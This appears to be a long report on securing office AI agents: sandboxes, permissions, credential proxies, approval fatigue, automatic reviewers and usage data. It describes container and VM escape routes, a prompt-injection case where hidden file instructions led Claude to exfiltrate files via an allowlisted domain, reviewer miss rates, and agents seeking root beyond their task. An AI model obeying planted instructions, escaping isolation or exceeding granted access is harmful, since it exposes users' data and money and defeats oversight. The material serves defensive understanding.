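xAI made a different choice for its Grok Bots. All of a user's bots share one cloud computer, including its files, browser logins and command-line credentials, though each has its own screen. One bot can therefore continue from work that another has saved. xAI's *Use the computer and apps* warns users not to store anything there that one of their bots should not be able to use. With separate computers, an employee could let one agent handle payroll and another handle travel without showing the salary files to both.

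Some companies may not want their agents' commands to run on a model provider's computers. When OpenAI announced that it would acquire Ona, it said Ona's technology would let agents work inside a customer's own cloud while OpenAI supplied the model and coordinated the work. The customer would control the computer and its logs, but the model would still have to receive whatever the agent read.

### Four ways to isolate an agent

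Wherever the commands run, they need to be isolated from the rest of the machine. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the commands can reach. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the memory, disks and network. Other programs have to send it requests, known as system calls, to open a file or start another program.

Bhardwaj describes two ways harmful code can gain more power. It can take over the administrator account, called root, which gives it access to files such as saved keys. Or it can exploit a flaw in the kernel, which can expose the memory of every program on the machine. An agent might try to become root simply to help it finish a task, without any bad intent.

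The lightest method is a **restricted process**, an ordinary program that the operating system's own features limit. Claude Code does this with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Its commands can read files but can write only inside the workspace, and they have no network access by default. They start almost as fast as any other program. But they share the kernel and most of the file system with the rest of the computer, so a command may be able to read a private document without exploiting any flaw.

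**Containers.** Linux builds containers from two features. Namespaces give a group of programs its own view of the system, including separate files, network and list of running programs. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory and processor time the group can use. If an agent accidentally writes a program that keeps starting copies of itself, these limits stop it from using up the whole machine's memory and processor time.

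A container can start quickly because it has no operating system to boot, but its programs still send system calls to the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel could let an agent escape the container and read other customers' data on the same machine. A filter called seccomp can block system calls the agent should not need, but the operator has to predict which ones those are. That is hard for a general-purpose agent, and a strict filter may block a legitimate program.

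gVisor places a substitute kernel between the agent's programs and the host's kernel. Its Sentry component intercepts system calls and handles them itself, and its Gofer component handles file access. Anthropic uses gVisor when Claude runs code in the ordinary claude.ai chat. An attacker who exploits a flaw in Sentry or Gofer controls only that component and needs a second flaw to reach the host's kernel. Bhardwaj warns that newer models are getting better at finding and combining such flaws.

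**Small virtual machines.** A virtual machine has its own kernel, which the processor helps keep separate from the host's. An agent that becomes root inside the machine, or even takes over its kernel, would still need a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine to gain any power over the host. Such flaws have often been in the code that simulates disks and network cards. QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, simulates many devices, and attackers have escaped through flaws in that code.

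Firecracker, which Amazon announced in 2018, reduces this risk by supporting only a few devices. It grew out of crosvm, a Google project written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Engineers can also restrict each simulated device separately, so that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the disk software does not also gain access to the network. Although the supporting software is small, the agent can still use a complete Linux system.

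| Method | What it shares with the host | How it starts | What a flaw could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel and most files | Almost immediately, like any program | The user's files, or the whole computer if the flaw is in the kernel |
| Container | The kernel | Quickly, with no operating system to boot | The host and the other containers on it |
| gVisor | The kernel, but with little direct access to it | By starting the substitute kernel first | The substitute kernel, and the host only after a second flaw |
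| Small virtual machine | The processor and the software that runs the machine | By booting its own kernel or restoring saved memory | The virtual machine, and the host if the flaw is in the software that runs it |

Bhardwaj says restoring saved memory can start a virtual machine in milliseconds, but does not specify the hardware or the size of the machine. Providers can also keep a pool of machines running so one is ready when a request arrives, though idle machines waste some memory and processor time.

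With virtual machines, switching between the guest and the host also takes time, the host cannot immediately reclaim memory the guest no longer needs, and sharing a graphics processor is difficult. Bhardwaj still advises companies to start with small virtual machines, because engineers can usually fix slow performance later but cannot undo a security breach. Bhardwaj's team at Google worked on the virtual machine software crosvm, so the advice is not neutral, but the reasoning holds for a cloud service with many customers on each machine. For one person running trusted code on a spare laptop, a container may well be enough.

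The names of these methods can be misleading. *Linux Container Environment Report* (simonw, 2026) describes Cowork's original environment, which was a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, not a container. Pluto Security found few restrictions inside the virtual machine and concluded that its boundary provided most of the protection. Anthropic says it kept the inner restrictions minimal because the outer ones would still hold if an agent gained root access.

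Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Companies often install security software that tracks what programs do on employees' laptops, but it cannot track activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterward but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. The security software cannot track cloud sessions either.

Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software in its products has been dependable, and that the failures came from parts it built itself. However, Schneier warned in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) that an ordinary virtual machine no longer reliably contains a model with strong hacking skills.

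Even perfect isolation protects only what is outside the boundary, so if an employee connects a folder containing all their documents, isolation does not protect those documents from the agent.

### Disposable and persistent machines

Anthropic creates Cowork's cloud sandbox for one session and then destroys it. The computer that xAI provides for Grok Bots keeps its files and logins between tasks. Whether the machine persists affects its cost, how the agent recovers from a failure, and how much information builds up on the machine.

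A persistent, always-on machine costs money even when the agent is idle. If the agent works for half an hour a day, the machine runs 48 times longer than necessary. Providers can avoid most of this cost by saving the disk and shutting the machine down. For example, Cloudflare's sandboxes sleep when idle and wake when a request arrives, and Cloudflare charges only for the processor time they use. The customer may still have to pay to store the disk.

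A disposable machine doesn't sit idle between tasks, but the agent may have to reinstall the same software for each one. In Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* (2026), starting a sandbox, downloading a software project and installing its dependencies took 30 seconds, while restoring the same setup from a backup took two. This is a single example from the vendor, but it suggests that preparing the software can matter more than the isolation method's startup time.

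**Recovery.** If an agent breaks a disposable machine, the provider can replace it with a clean one, but work on the old machine may be lost. Cowork keeps the files Claude delivers to the user, but not other working files. If an agent preparing the weekly sales report delivered Monday's summary but not its database, it might have to rebuild the database in a new session on Tuesday.

A persistent machine keeps the database, along with any broken settings or half-finished installations. Snapshots, which are saved copies of the disk, let the agent return to an earlier state. Bhardwaj mentions a Codex run of about three days, which would be very wasteful to restart from the beginning. Snapshots also let an agent try two solutions from the same starting point and keep the better one.

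Saving the whole disk in every snapshot would take a lot of storage. Suppose an agent with a 10 GB disk saves a snapshot every ten minutes for three days. Full copies for all 432 snapshots would take 4,320 GB. If 20 MB changes between snapshots, saving one full copy and then just the changes takes about 19 GB.

A disk snapshot does not include running programs, so the agent has to restart them. In the design Bhardwaj describes, the system can also report that it has accepted a snapshot before the upload finishes. If the machine fails after that report but before the upload finishes, the agent may not be able to return to that snapshot.

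Restoring a snapshot does not undo anything the agent has done elsewhere. If the provider restores the computer to a state from before the agent sent Friday's report, the agent's record of sending it may disappear, but the email will still be in the recipients' inboxes. The agent should check the sent mail before sending the report again, as it should after a dropped connection.

A disposable machine limits how long copies of private files stay on it, but the conversation and the delivered files remain in the user's account. On a persistent machine, old downloads and browser data can build up for months unless someone deletes them.

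Browser data can persist even when the product looks like a chat. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that the cloud browser keeps cookies and logins separate from those on the user's device. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI had earlier said that this browser would not sign in to websites. Users can clear the data for one site or all sites, but they will then have to sign in again for the agent.

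Someone who broke into a Cowork sandbox would find that session's files and access tokens that expire within hours. The sandbox does not store the logins for connectors. The intruder would lose access to the machine when the session ended.

A persistent computer is a more valuable target because it may hold months of work and browsers that are still signed in. Websites recognize a signed-in browser by its cookies, so an intruder who copies them can often open the account without the password. Grok Bots share a computer, so the cookies on it could include the logins for every bot's work.

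An intruder could also hide a program on a persistent disk and have it run again the next day. Destroying a disposable sandbox would remove such a program, but not changes to anything stored outside the sandbox, such as the agent's memory or a connected folder. Anthropic warns that malicious instructions saved in such places can return each time the agent starts, even on a new machine.

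## Permissions, passwords and approvals

An agent can do serious harm without leaving its sandbox. It can send a confidential contract to the wrong person if it has access to an employee's email, or pay a bill twice if it has access to a bank account. The sandbox does not prevent either mistake, because the email service and the bank are outside it and treat the agent's requests as legitimate.

Suppose the owner of a small shop receives an emailed invoice for $1,840 from a printing company and tells an agent, "Pay this invoice." The agent has to find the email, read the attached PDF, and send the money to the account number on it. Several controls can stop or limit the payment, starting with which accounts the owner has connected to the agent.

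### Connected accounts and their rights

The agent needs access to the owner's email and bank account. Many services grant this through a standard called OAuth. The owner signs in on the service's own page and agrees to a list of rights. The service then issues a token, a string of characters that gives the agent only those rights. The owner can later cancel the token without changing the password. In a company, an administrator may have to agree first. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, after an administrator adds a custom app to ChatGPT, each employee still has to link their own account to it.

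To pay the invoice, the agent needs permission to read email but not to send or delete it. The bank's connector might have separate functions for checking the balance, preparing a payment and sending one. If the owner allows only the first two, the agent can fill in the payment and the owner can send it from the bank's own app. This takes the owner a minute and means the agent can't move money. Anthropic recommends similar limits for databases, and says companies can deploy an agent much more widely if it can read a database but not change it.

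Read access is also risky, because an agent that can read a whole mailbox might copy something private into a web search or a message. Connecting one folder of invoices is safer than connecting the entire account. Anthropic warns that the operator of a remote connector can change what the connector does after the user has approved it, whereas a company can inspect a program on its own computers and keep the same version.

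### The network filter

The next control limits where the agent can send data. All traffic from the sandbox goes through a proxy, a server that blocks connections to any site not on an allowlist. OpenAI's hosted containers work this way, according to Xu and colleagues. In Claude Code, the proxy prompts the user when a command tries to reach a new site.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. An agent with open network access could send out any private keys it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system to give itself network access.

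For the invoice, the allowlist might contain only the email service and the bank. If the agent tries to upload the PDF to a free conversion website, the proxy blocks the upload. But it won't block a payment to the wrong account, because that request also goes to the bank.

Cowork had a similar gap, which an outside researcher reported to Anthropic. Its allowlist included Anthropic's servers because the product cannot work without them. In the attack, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic concluded that allowing a site means allowing everything an agent can do there. It added a proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the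 session's token.

A proxy can enforce narrower rules if it inspects the content of each request as well as the address. The cloud version of Claude Code has such a proxy for git, the system programmers use to store versions of their code. The proxy checks that the agent is changing only the branch, or line of work, that the user has chosen. A proxy for the bank could refuse any payment to an account that isn't on the owner's list of suppliers. But someone would have to write and maintain these rules for every service, and an agent might use hundreds of services.

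### Keeping passwords from the model

A model can repeat anything it has read, including a password. OpenAI's containers therefore give the model and its programs only a placeholder. When a request leaves for an approved destination, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key. The payment might look like this:

```
                 What the agent sends     What the bank receives
key              BANK_KEY_PLACEHOLDER     the real key
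amount           $1,840.00                $1,840.00
pay to account   ending 4471              ending 4471
```

If the agent sends the placeholder to a stranger, the stranger can't use it. But the agent can still misuse the real key without seeing it, because the proxy adds the key to mistaken payments as well as correct ones.

Many websites have no such key and require a person to sign in with a password. OpenAI's dots have been able to sign in to these sites since December 2, 2026, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The login can come from ChatGPT's own password manager, a connected 1Password account, or the password manager on the owner's phone. With 1Password, the owner chooses a saved login, checks the website's address and approves the sign-in, and OpenAI says the model doesn't see the password. The owner can also type the password into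 a form that passes it directly to the browser. These protections don't cover a password the owner pastes into the chat or saves in a document.

The dot then stays signed in until the website ends the session. If its owner approves a sign-in to the printing company's website on Monday, the dot may still have access on Thursday, when it is working on something else.

### Approval fatigue

Before the payment goes out, the harness can pause and ask the owner to approve it. If it shows the payee, account number and amount, the owner can compare them with an earlier invoice, which isn't possible if the harness asks only whether the agent may use the bank connector.

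Approvals also have to come before the actions they are meant to control. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, an attacker put a command in a project's settings, and Claude Code read the settings and ran the command before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic has since made Claude Code wait for the user's answer before doing either.

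People approve nearly every permission request an agent makes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. Most of the requests are probably for harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Many users also turn off some or all of these requests. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks turned off.

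Anthropic tested users' attention more directly. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. During each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

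The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than they would at work. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that repeated requests make people less attentive. Adding the testers' decisions to the reviewer's would have helped very little, because the testers refused only six commands that the reviewer allowed, and both allowed another 110.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some plans because they want a different design rather than because they have safety concerns, but a plan does give them more to judge.

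One remedy is for the agent to ask less often. In Anthropic's internal use, letting Claude work freely inside a sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%. Sandboxing works for commands whose effects stay in the sandbox, but not for the payment. Anthropic also found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it is working.

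### Automatic reviewers

The other remedy is to have a second model review the actions. Claude Code calls this auto mode, and it works in several steps:

1. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder, without a review.
2. For other actions, the reviewing model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick check blocks the action, the same model reasons through the case and makes the final decision.
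4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to allow something dangerous, and removes the results because they may contain hidden instructions.

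For the invoice, the reviewer receives "Pay this invoice" and a payment of $1,840 to an account ending in 4471, but not the PDF, so it can't check that the account number is right. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem with computing jobs, where the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up or invented a job name that the user never gave. A simple program that compared the account number with last month's would be more useful here than a second model.

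These are the published error rates:

| Test | Cases | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Dangerous commands in the study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not measured |

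At a rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 500 ordinary actions would be blocked unnecessarily about twice. The quick check alone would block 8.5% of them, or more than 40. Adding the slower check removes most of these errors but lets more of the harmful actions through. On the 52 real cases, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday mistakes, but it represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An instruction to "sort out the printer's bill" could cause the same error, because the owner might mean either paying the bill or disputing it.

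The reviewer has improved since March. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with invented cases, and Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen it. The reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's cases fell from 12% to 7%, and it also fell on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much less favorable result. In a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous permission decisions in managing computer systems, auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of them changed files inside the project folder, which Claude Code allows without a review. The test probably exaggerates the everyday miss rate because it selected hard cases, but it shows how much auto mode's protection depends on which actions reach the reviewer.

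Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Auto mode became the default in Claude Code for most individual subscribers and small teams in August. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude applications would follow. The published tests cover only Claude Code, so they provide little evidence about payments, email or other office tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. Auto mode's reviewer also treats some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, as off limits, so users who want to do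 these things have to leave auto mode or do them themselves.

### Logs, undo and the agent's identity

If the agent pays the invoice twice, a log can help the owner find the second payment. On December 2, Dots gained an Activity view that lists the tasks a dot is working on or has finished, and the steps it took in each. But a log may look normal even when something has gone wrong. Anthropic points out that if misleading text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

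The owner can usually restore an old version of a file or delete a calendar entry, but recovering a bank transfer may require help from the bank or the recipient. So it makes sense to require approval for payments, as for emails, even if the agent can edit files freely.

Some mistakes also remain in the agent's memory. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says owners currently can't view, delete or directly change a dot's individual memories. If a dot has remembered an old account number for the printing company, the owner can tell it the new one but can't confirm that the old one is gone.

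Logs are more useful when the agent has its own identity. If an agent signs in to a bank as its owner and makes a payment, the bank's records show only that the owner made it. With a separate account, the records can show which actions were the agent's, and the owner can revoke the agent's access without losing their own. Cowork's original virtual machine received a token for each session, which had fewer rights than the user and could be canceled separately.

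1Password describes a customer who treated OpenClaw like a new employee. The customer first installed it on a main laptop, became alarmed at how much it could access, then moved it to a separate Mac mini and gave the agent its own email address and 1Password account. Separate access is harder to arrange with a personal bank account, which may not allow a second user with limited rights.

### How OpenAI combines the controls

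OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace for each dot, secure sign-ins, Custom Rules and a separate check before a dot acts. Custom Rules let owners set their preferences for what a dot does on its own, so the shop's owner could tell the dot to prepare payments to suppliers but never to answer their emails. A separate check is valuable because an agent that has misread an invoice is likely to miss the mistake when it checks its own payment.

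Owners also control which websites a dot can open. The "Always ask" setting makes the dot ask before opening each new site, and OpenAI advises against "Always allow." Whatever the settings, OpenAI says that owners must take over to transfer money or change a password. A dot is designed to ask before making a payment or a booking. The shop's owner would have to make a bank transfer personally, but if the printing company accepts cards on its website, the dot could presumably pay there after asking.

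OpenAI also uses agents of this kind internally. In a November 2026 description of how it secures persistent agents like OpenClaw, OpenAI lists five measures: trusted control services, the Codex sandbox, automatic review, agent identity and observability. Control services are normally programs that manage what the agent may do and that it can't reach, and observability means keeping records detailed enough for staff to follow its work. Automatic review relies on a model's judgment, which can be wrong, but the fixed limits of a sandbox and a restricted account still apply when the reviewer makes a mistake.

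### Whether the website has to agree

The owner can give the agent permission to act, but the company that runs a website may not want to deal with the agent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over this conflict. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to the appeals court's opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions for navigating Amazon's website.

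Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products did not have permission to use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court issued a preliminary injunction, which barred Perplexity from letting the assistant use the store while the case continued.

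Amazon argued that Perplexity's Comet broke its terms of service, made shopping on the site worse and put customers' privacy at risk. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon also said it has to filter out false ad views caused by AI agents before it bills advertisers. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser after agreeing in 2024 to pause agentic shopping. Perplexity replied that the assistant had done Amazon no real harm.

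On August 4, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how this law applies to AI agents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The court found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim because the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. It also found that an injunction would burden Perplexity unnecessarily and hold back a new technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute and two civil liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law.

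After the ruling, the case went back to the district court. Amazon said it remained confident and was evaluating its "next steps." According to Retail Insight Network, the appeals court limited its decision to the facts before it and did not set general rules for agents or rule out liability under other laws.

The court noted that Comet's assistant needs direction from its user and works through a browser on the user's computer. A dot, by contrast, has a browser on OpenAI's computers and can start work without being asked, so a court might be less willing to treat the user as the one visiting the site.

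The ruling also does not require websites to serve agents. The printing company could block the shop owner's agent from its payment page, as Amazon has done with Muse.

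## What people use these agents for

Personal errands are a small part of the recorded use of office agents, although shopping led to the Amazon lawsuit. Most of the records come from the companies that sell the agents. These companies can classify millions of sessions, but their figures usually show what users asked for, not how well the agents did it.

### Claude Cowork

Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organizations between May 11 and 31, 2026. An automated system assigned each session to one of 20 categories of work, and no human analyst read individual sessions.

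| Category | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Business process and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| DevOps and infrastructure | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis and business intelligence | 5.8% |
| Document processing and extraction | 4.1% |
| Sales and revenue operations | 4.0% |
| Personal assistance | 3.8% |
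| Education | 2.4% |
| Meeting intelligence | 1.8% |
| Legal and compliance | 1.3% |
| Customer support | 0.8% |
| Seven other categories together | About 4% |

The largest category includes pulling scattered updates into one report, building a checklist for new employees, and reconciling spreadsheets. Collab365 Spaces' *Anthropic says most Claude Cowork use is business work not coding* (2026) adds the example of turning a folder of contracts into a list of renewals with risks flagged. It also says more than 90% of Cowork use was not software development. This is correct for the software development category alone, but the share falls to about 84% if DevOps, the work of deploying and running software, is also excluded.

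Anthropic calls about half of this use "the work around the work", meaning tasks that many jobs involve but that are rarely anyone's main responsibility. The data can't establish that these tasks were secondary for the people who requested them, because the system classified the work without regard to the user's job and had no separate categories for finance, marketing or human resources. Reconciling spreadsheets, for example, is a bookkeeper's main work but may be a side task for a sales manager.

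Anthropic capped the number of sessions it collected per hour, so the sample underrepresents busy hours and can't show growth. It also left out earlier weeks because the categories' shares had shifted around May 11, apparently after it changed its labeling. Small differences between categories therefore probably mean little.

### Codex and Perplexity

People use Codex for much more technical work than they use ordinary ChatGPT for. In a sample of more than 10 million messages from business customers, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* found that coding and "system or agent operations" made up nearly 75% of the messages to agents. The most common use of ordinary ChatGPT was writing. Recruiters devoted 32% of their agent messages to system and agent operations, and designers devoted almost 60% of theirs to coding. Some of this may be office work done by technical means. For example, a recruiter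 who wants a fresh list of candidates every morning might ask Codex to set up a scheduled task.

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to sort Codex requests by the outcome the user wanted. All six researchers work at OpenAI or did the study as its paid contractors. Software tasks were the most common among individuals, outside organizations and OpenAI's own staff. But at outside organizations, managers, executives and people in sales, marketing and recruiting often used Codex to produce documents and other written material.

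The contrast with Cowork probably has more to do with the products than with what agents can do. Programmers who use Claude have Claude Code for their main work, while OpenAI's customers use Codex for both programming and office tasks.

Consumers seem to use agents for a broader range of tasks. Johnston and colleagues summarize a 2025 study of Perplexity's browser agent, in which early users gave it tasks in productivity, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel. A 2026 study compared similar tasks in Perplexity's search product and its more independent agent, Computer. The agent did much more of the work itself, reduced completion time, and led people to attempt a wider range of tasks.

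### Cases from everyday work

These categories describe the subject of the work, so they don't show how often an agent sorts mail, fills in web forms or watches for changes. Individual cases give more detail, but nearly all come from vendors and few include error counts.

Spreadsheet tasks in accounting can be large. Basis, a startup that builds agents for accounting, gave GPT-6 Astra a tax workbook with 50 tabs. According to OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra*, the model finished in half the time that GPT-5.6 Sol had needed. The test compared two models, so it doesn't show how much an accountant would have had to correct.

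OpenAI describes several ways its finance department uses agents in its regular work. For profit-and-loss reports, the agent connects accounting data, spreadsheets, dashboards and earlier reports to executives, identifies what caused the main changes, and checks that the outputs agree. Staff then verify the explanations, which is easier than finding them but still requires knowledge of the business.

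For research, the same department uses agents to answer investors' questions. The agent searches only approved sources, drafts responses and meeting materials, and saves the final answers for reuse. An error that gets through the review could therefore reappear in later answers. Using only approved sources makes each answer easier to trace, but it also makes the task much narrower than research on the open web.

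The department's treasury staff use an agent to organize their email. It links messages to banking projects, notes what is delaying each project, and tracks the identity checks that banks require. It then recommends the next step and drafts a reply, and the staff decide whether to follow the recommendation. Sorting is a good task for an agent because a person can usually correct a misplaced item, but the person has to notice the mistake first, as Willison did when Cowork recommended publishing a draft that was already in a software manual.

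Agents that book appointments during a phone call have to work quickly. Asteroid (2026), which builds agents that operate other companies' software, describes customers who use a voice agent to talk to patients on the phone. While the patient waits, Asteroid's agent navigates the clinic's record system and books the appointment. Taking a new screenshot after every click made this too slow, so Asteroid welcomed newer Claude models that can plan several actions together. The patient can presumably confirm the time before hanging up, but can't check that the agent has opened the right chart.

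There is less evidence about personal bookings. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it showed the model looking for a pediatrician, searching for an apartment and making an appointment at a motor vehicle office. These demonstrations don't show how many people use agents for such errands.

In recurring monitoring, an agent often produces the same report on a schedule. OpenAI's finance department gives an agent data from several sources about its advertising campaigns. The agent estimates how the return changes with spending and recommends each week where to spend the next marketing dollar. People still have to decide whether to move the money. They also need to check the method from time to time, since an agent that misreads one campaign's data may repeat the mistake every week.

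### Healthcare and old professional software

Medical offices often need to move information between systems that don't connect. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) gives the example of an MRI scan that the insurer has to authorize. The information the insurer needs may already be in the patient's electronic health record, but an employee still has to find it and enter it on the insurer's website.

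OpenAI's healthcare agents do this kind of work through screen control, so the hospital doesn't need a connector for each system. The hospital can decide what the agent may access and when it needs approval, and can log its actions.

OpenAI tested its models on simulated inbox tasks designed by physicians, with the models at their maximum reasoning setting. Pennic (2026), in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare*, describes a task about a child with a fracture:

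1. The agent reads the notes on the fracture and the log of the child's weight.
2. It drafts a message to the caregiver with instructions for ibuprofen and for looking after the cast.
3. It writes separate notes for the child's chart.
4. It leaves the message unsent and the notes unsigned, so that a clinician can check them.

The clinician needs to check the weight closely, because a child's dose depends on it. If the agent mistook 44 pounds for 44 kilograms, the dose would be more than twice what it should be, and the message would still look normal.

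GPT-6 Astra received a clinical safety rating of 99% across 325 tasks. Physicians assessed its work 646 times, about twice per task, and called it very or extremely helpful in 93% of those assessments. If the safety rating refers to whole tasks, about three had a problem. But Pennic also describes the 99% as a share of the model's actions, and a task contains many actions, so more tasks could have been affected.

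These are good results for difficult work, but if 1% of drafts were unsafe, a hospital group that received 1,000 such messages a day would have to catch about ten unsafe drafts each day. Clinicians who have signed hundreds of good drafts may become less attentive, as the paid testers did when they approved Claude Code's commands. A simulation also can't show how the agent would handle a particular hospital's duplicate records or an insurer's newly redesigned forms.

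Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*, reports that these three companies and Ambience are trying the agents on referrals and authorization requests, among other work. CVS Health and Cigna run insurance businesses, while Abridge and Ambience make AI software for clinicians. OpenAI also mentions discharge planning and contact with patients between visits. The companies' participation shows that they see a use for the agents, but not how well the agents perform in routine care.

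### How many people use agents

Johnston and colleagues measured adoption in June 2026 by calculating what share of the people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days had used Codex.

| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts, free and paid | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business and enterprise accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
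| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

The figure of under 1% includes people with free accounts, so the share among paying subscribers is probably higher. The number of Codex users also only approximates the number of agent users, because some people use Codex just to ask questions and some ChatGPT users already get help from an agent. In the week before June 11, 60.3% of requests to Codex led it to use an outside tool, compared with 21.9% of requests to ChatGPT.

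The token figures are much higher than the user figures because a small number of people use Codex heavily. Among legal staff at outside organizations, Codex produced 17.6% of all output tokens but only 1.9% of the average user's. A company's token total could therefore be high even if most of its lawyers had never used Codex.

The number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the share of active users at organizations outside OpenAI who used Codex was just above zero in August 2025. OpenAI reported that in that time the number of non-developer users grew 189-fold at organizations and 137-fold among individuals.

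OpenAI reported in August that weekly use of Codex by legal staff at its business customers had grown 108-fold since February, compared with fivefold for engineers. The larger multiple partly reflects a small starting number. If one lawyer in 5,000 had used Codex in February, 108-fold growth would bring the share to about 2%.

People are also giving agents larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 35.4% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would take an hour or more, and by May 2026 the share was 70.2%. The share making at least one request of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The sample was one in a thousand individual users, all of whom had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The estimates are based on what people requested and don't show whether the agent succeeded.

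Most Codex users at organizations outside OpenAI run one task at a time. In the week before June 11, 67.4% of them never had two tasks running at once, while 28.6% of OpenAI's staff had at least five running at once at some point.

All of these adoption figures predate ChatGPT Work and dots, and the Cowork sample predates Cowork's web and mobile versions, so more office workers probably use agents now. The August report's 64% figure for Codex's share of business customers' tokens also dates from June.

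### Why use differs so much

OpenAI's staff can use Codex without limits, know the models well, and get training and encouragement from their employer. Johnston and colleagues present them as an example of what use might look like once most obstacles are gone, but acknowledge that they are not typical. Because OpenAI removed all of these obstacles for the same people, the comparison can't show which one matters most. The Next Web criticized the paper for not addressing whether OpenAI encourages its employees to use Codex, though the paper does describe training sessions and an internal effort to spread the product. Still, employees of a company that sells an agent have more reason than most people to use it.

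Some evidence suggests that agents are hard to start using. In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff used Codex for almost none of their AI work. By early April it produced about 20% of their output tokens, and within another month about 75%. Training may have helped, but the product was also improving. Anthropic found that Claude Code sessions succeeded more often when users knew more about the subject, though experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. So users may need to know enough to direct and check the work, but may not need to be experts.

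Cost is a weaker explanation for the low numbers. OpenAI had already opened Codex to free accounts, and most people with a business account presumably don't pay for it themselves. More than four-fifths of the active users at organizations still hadn't used Codex in the previous month. Cost could matter more for heavy use, since outside customers, unlike OpenAI's employees, don't have unlimited use.

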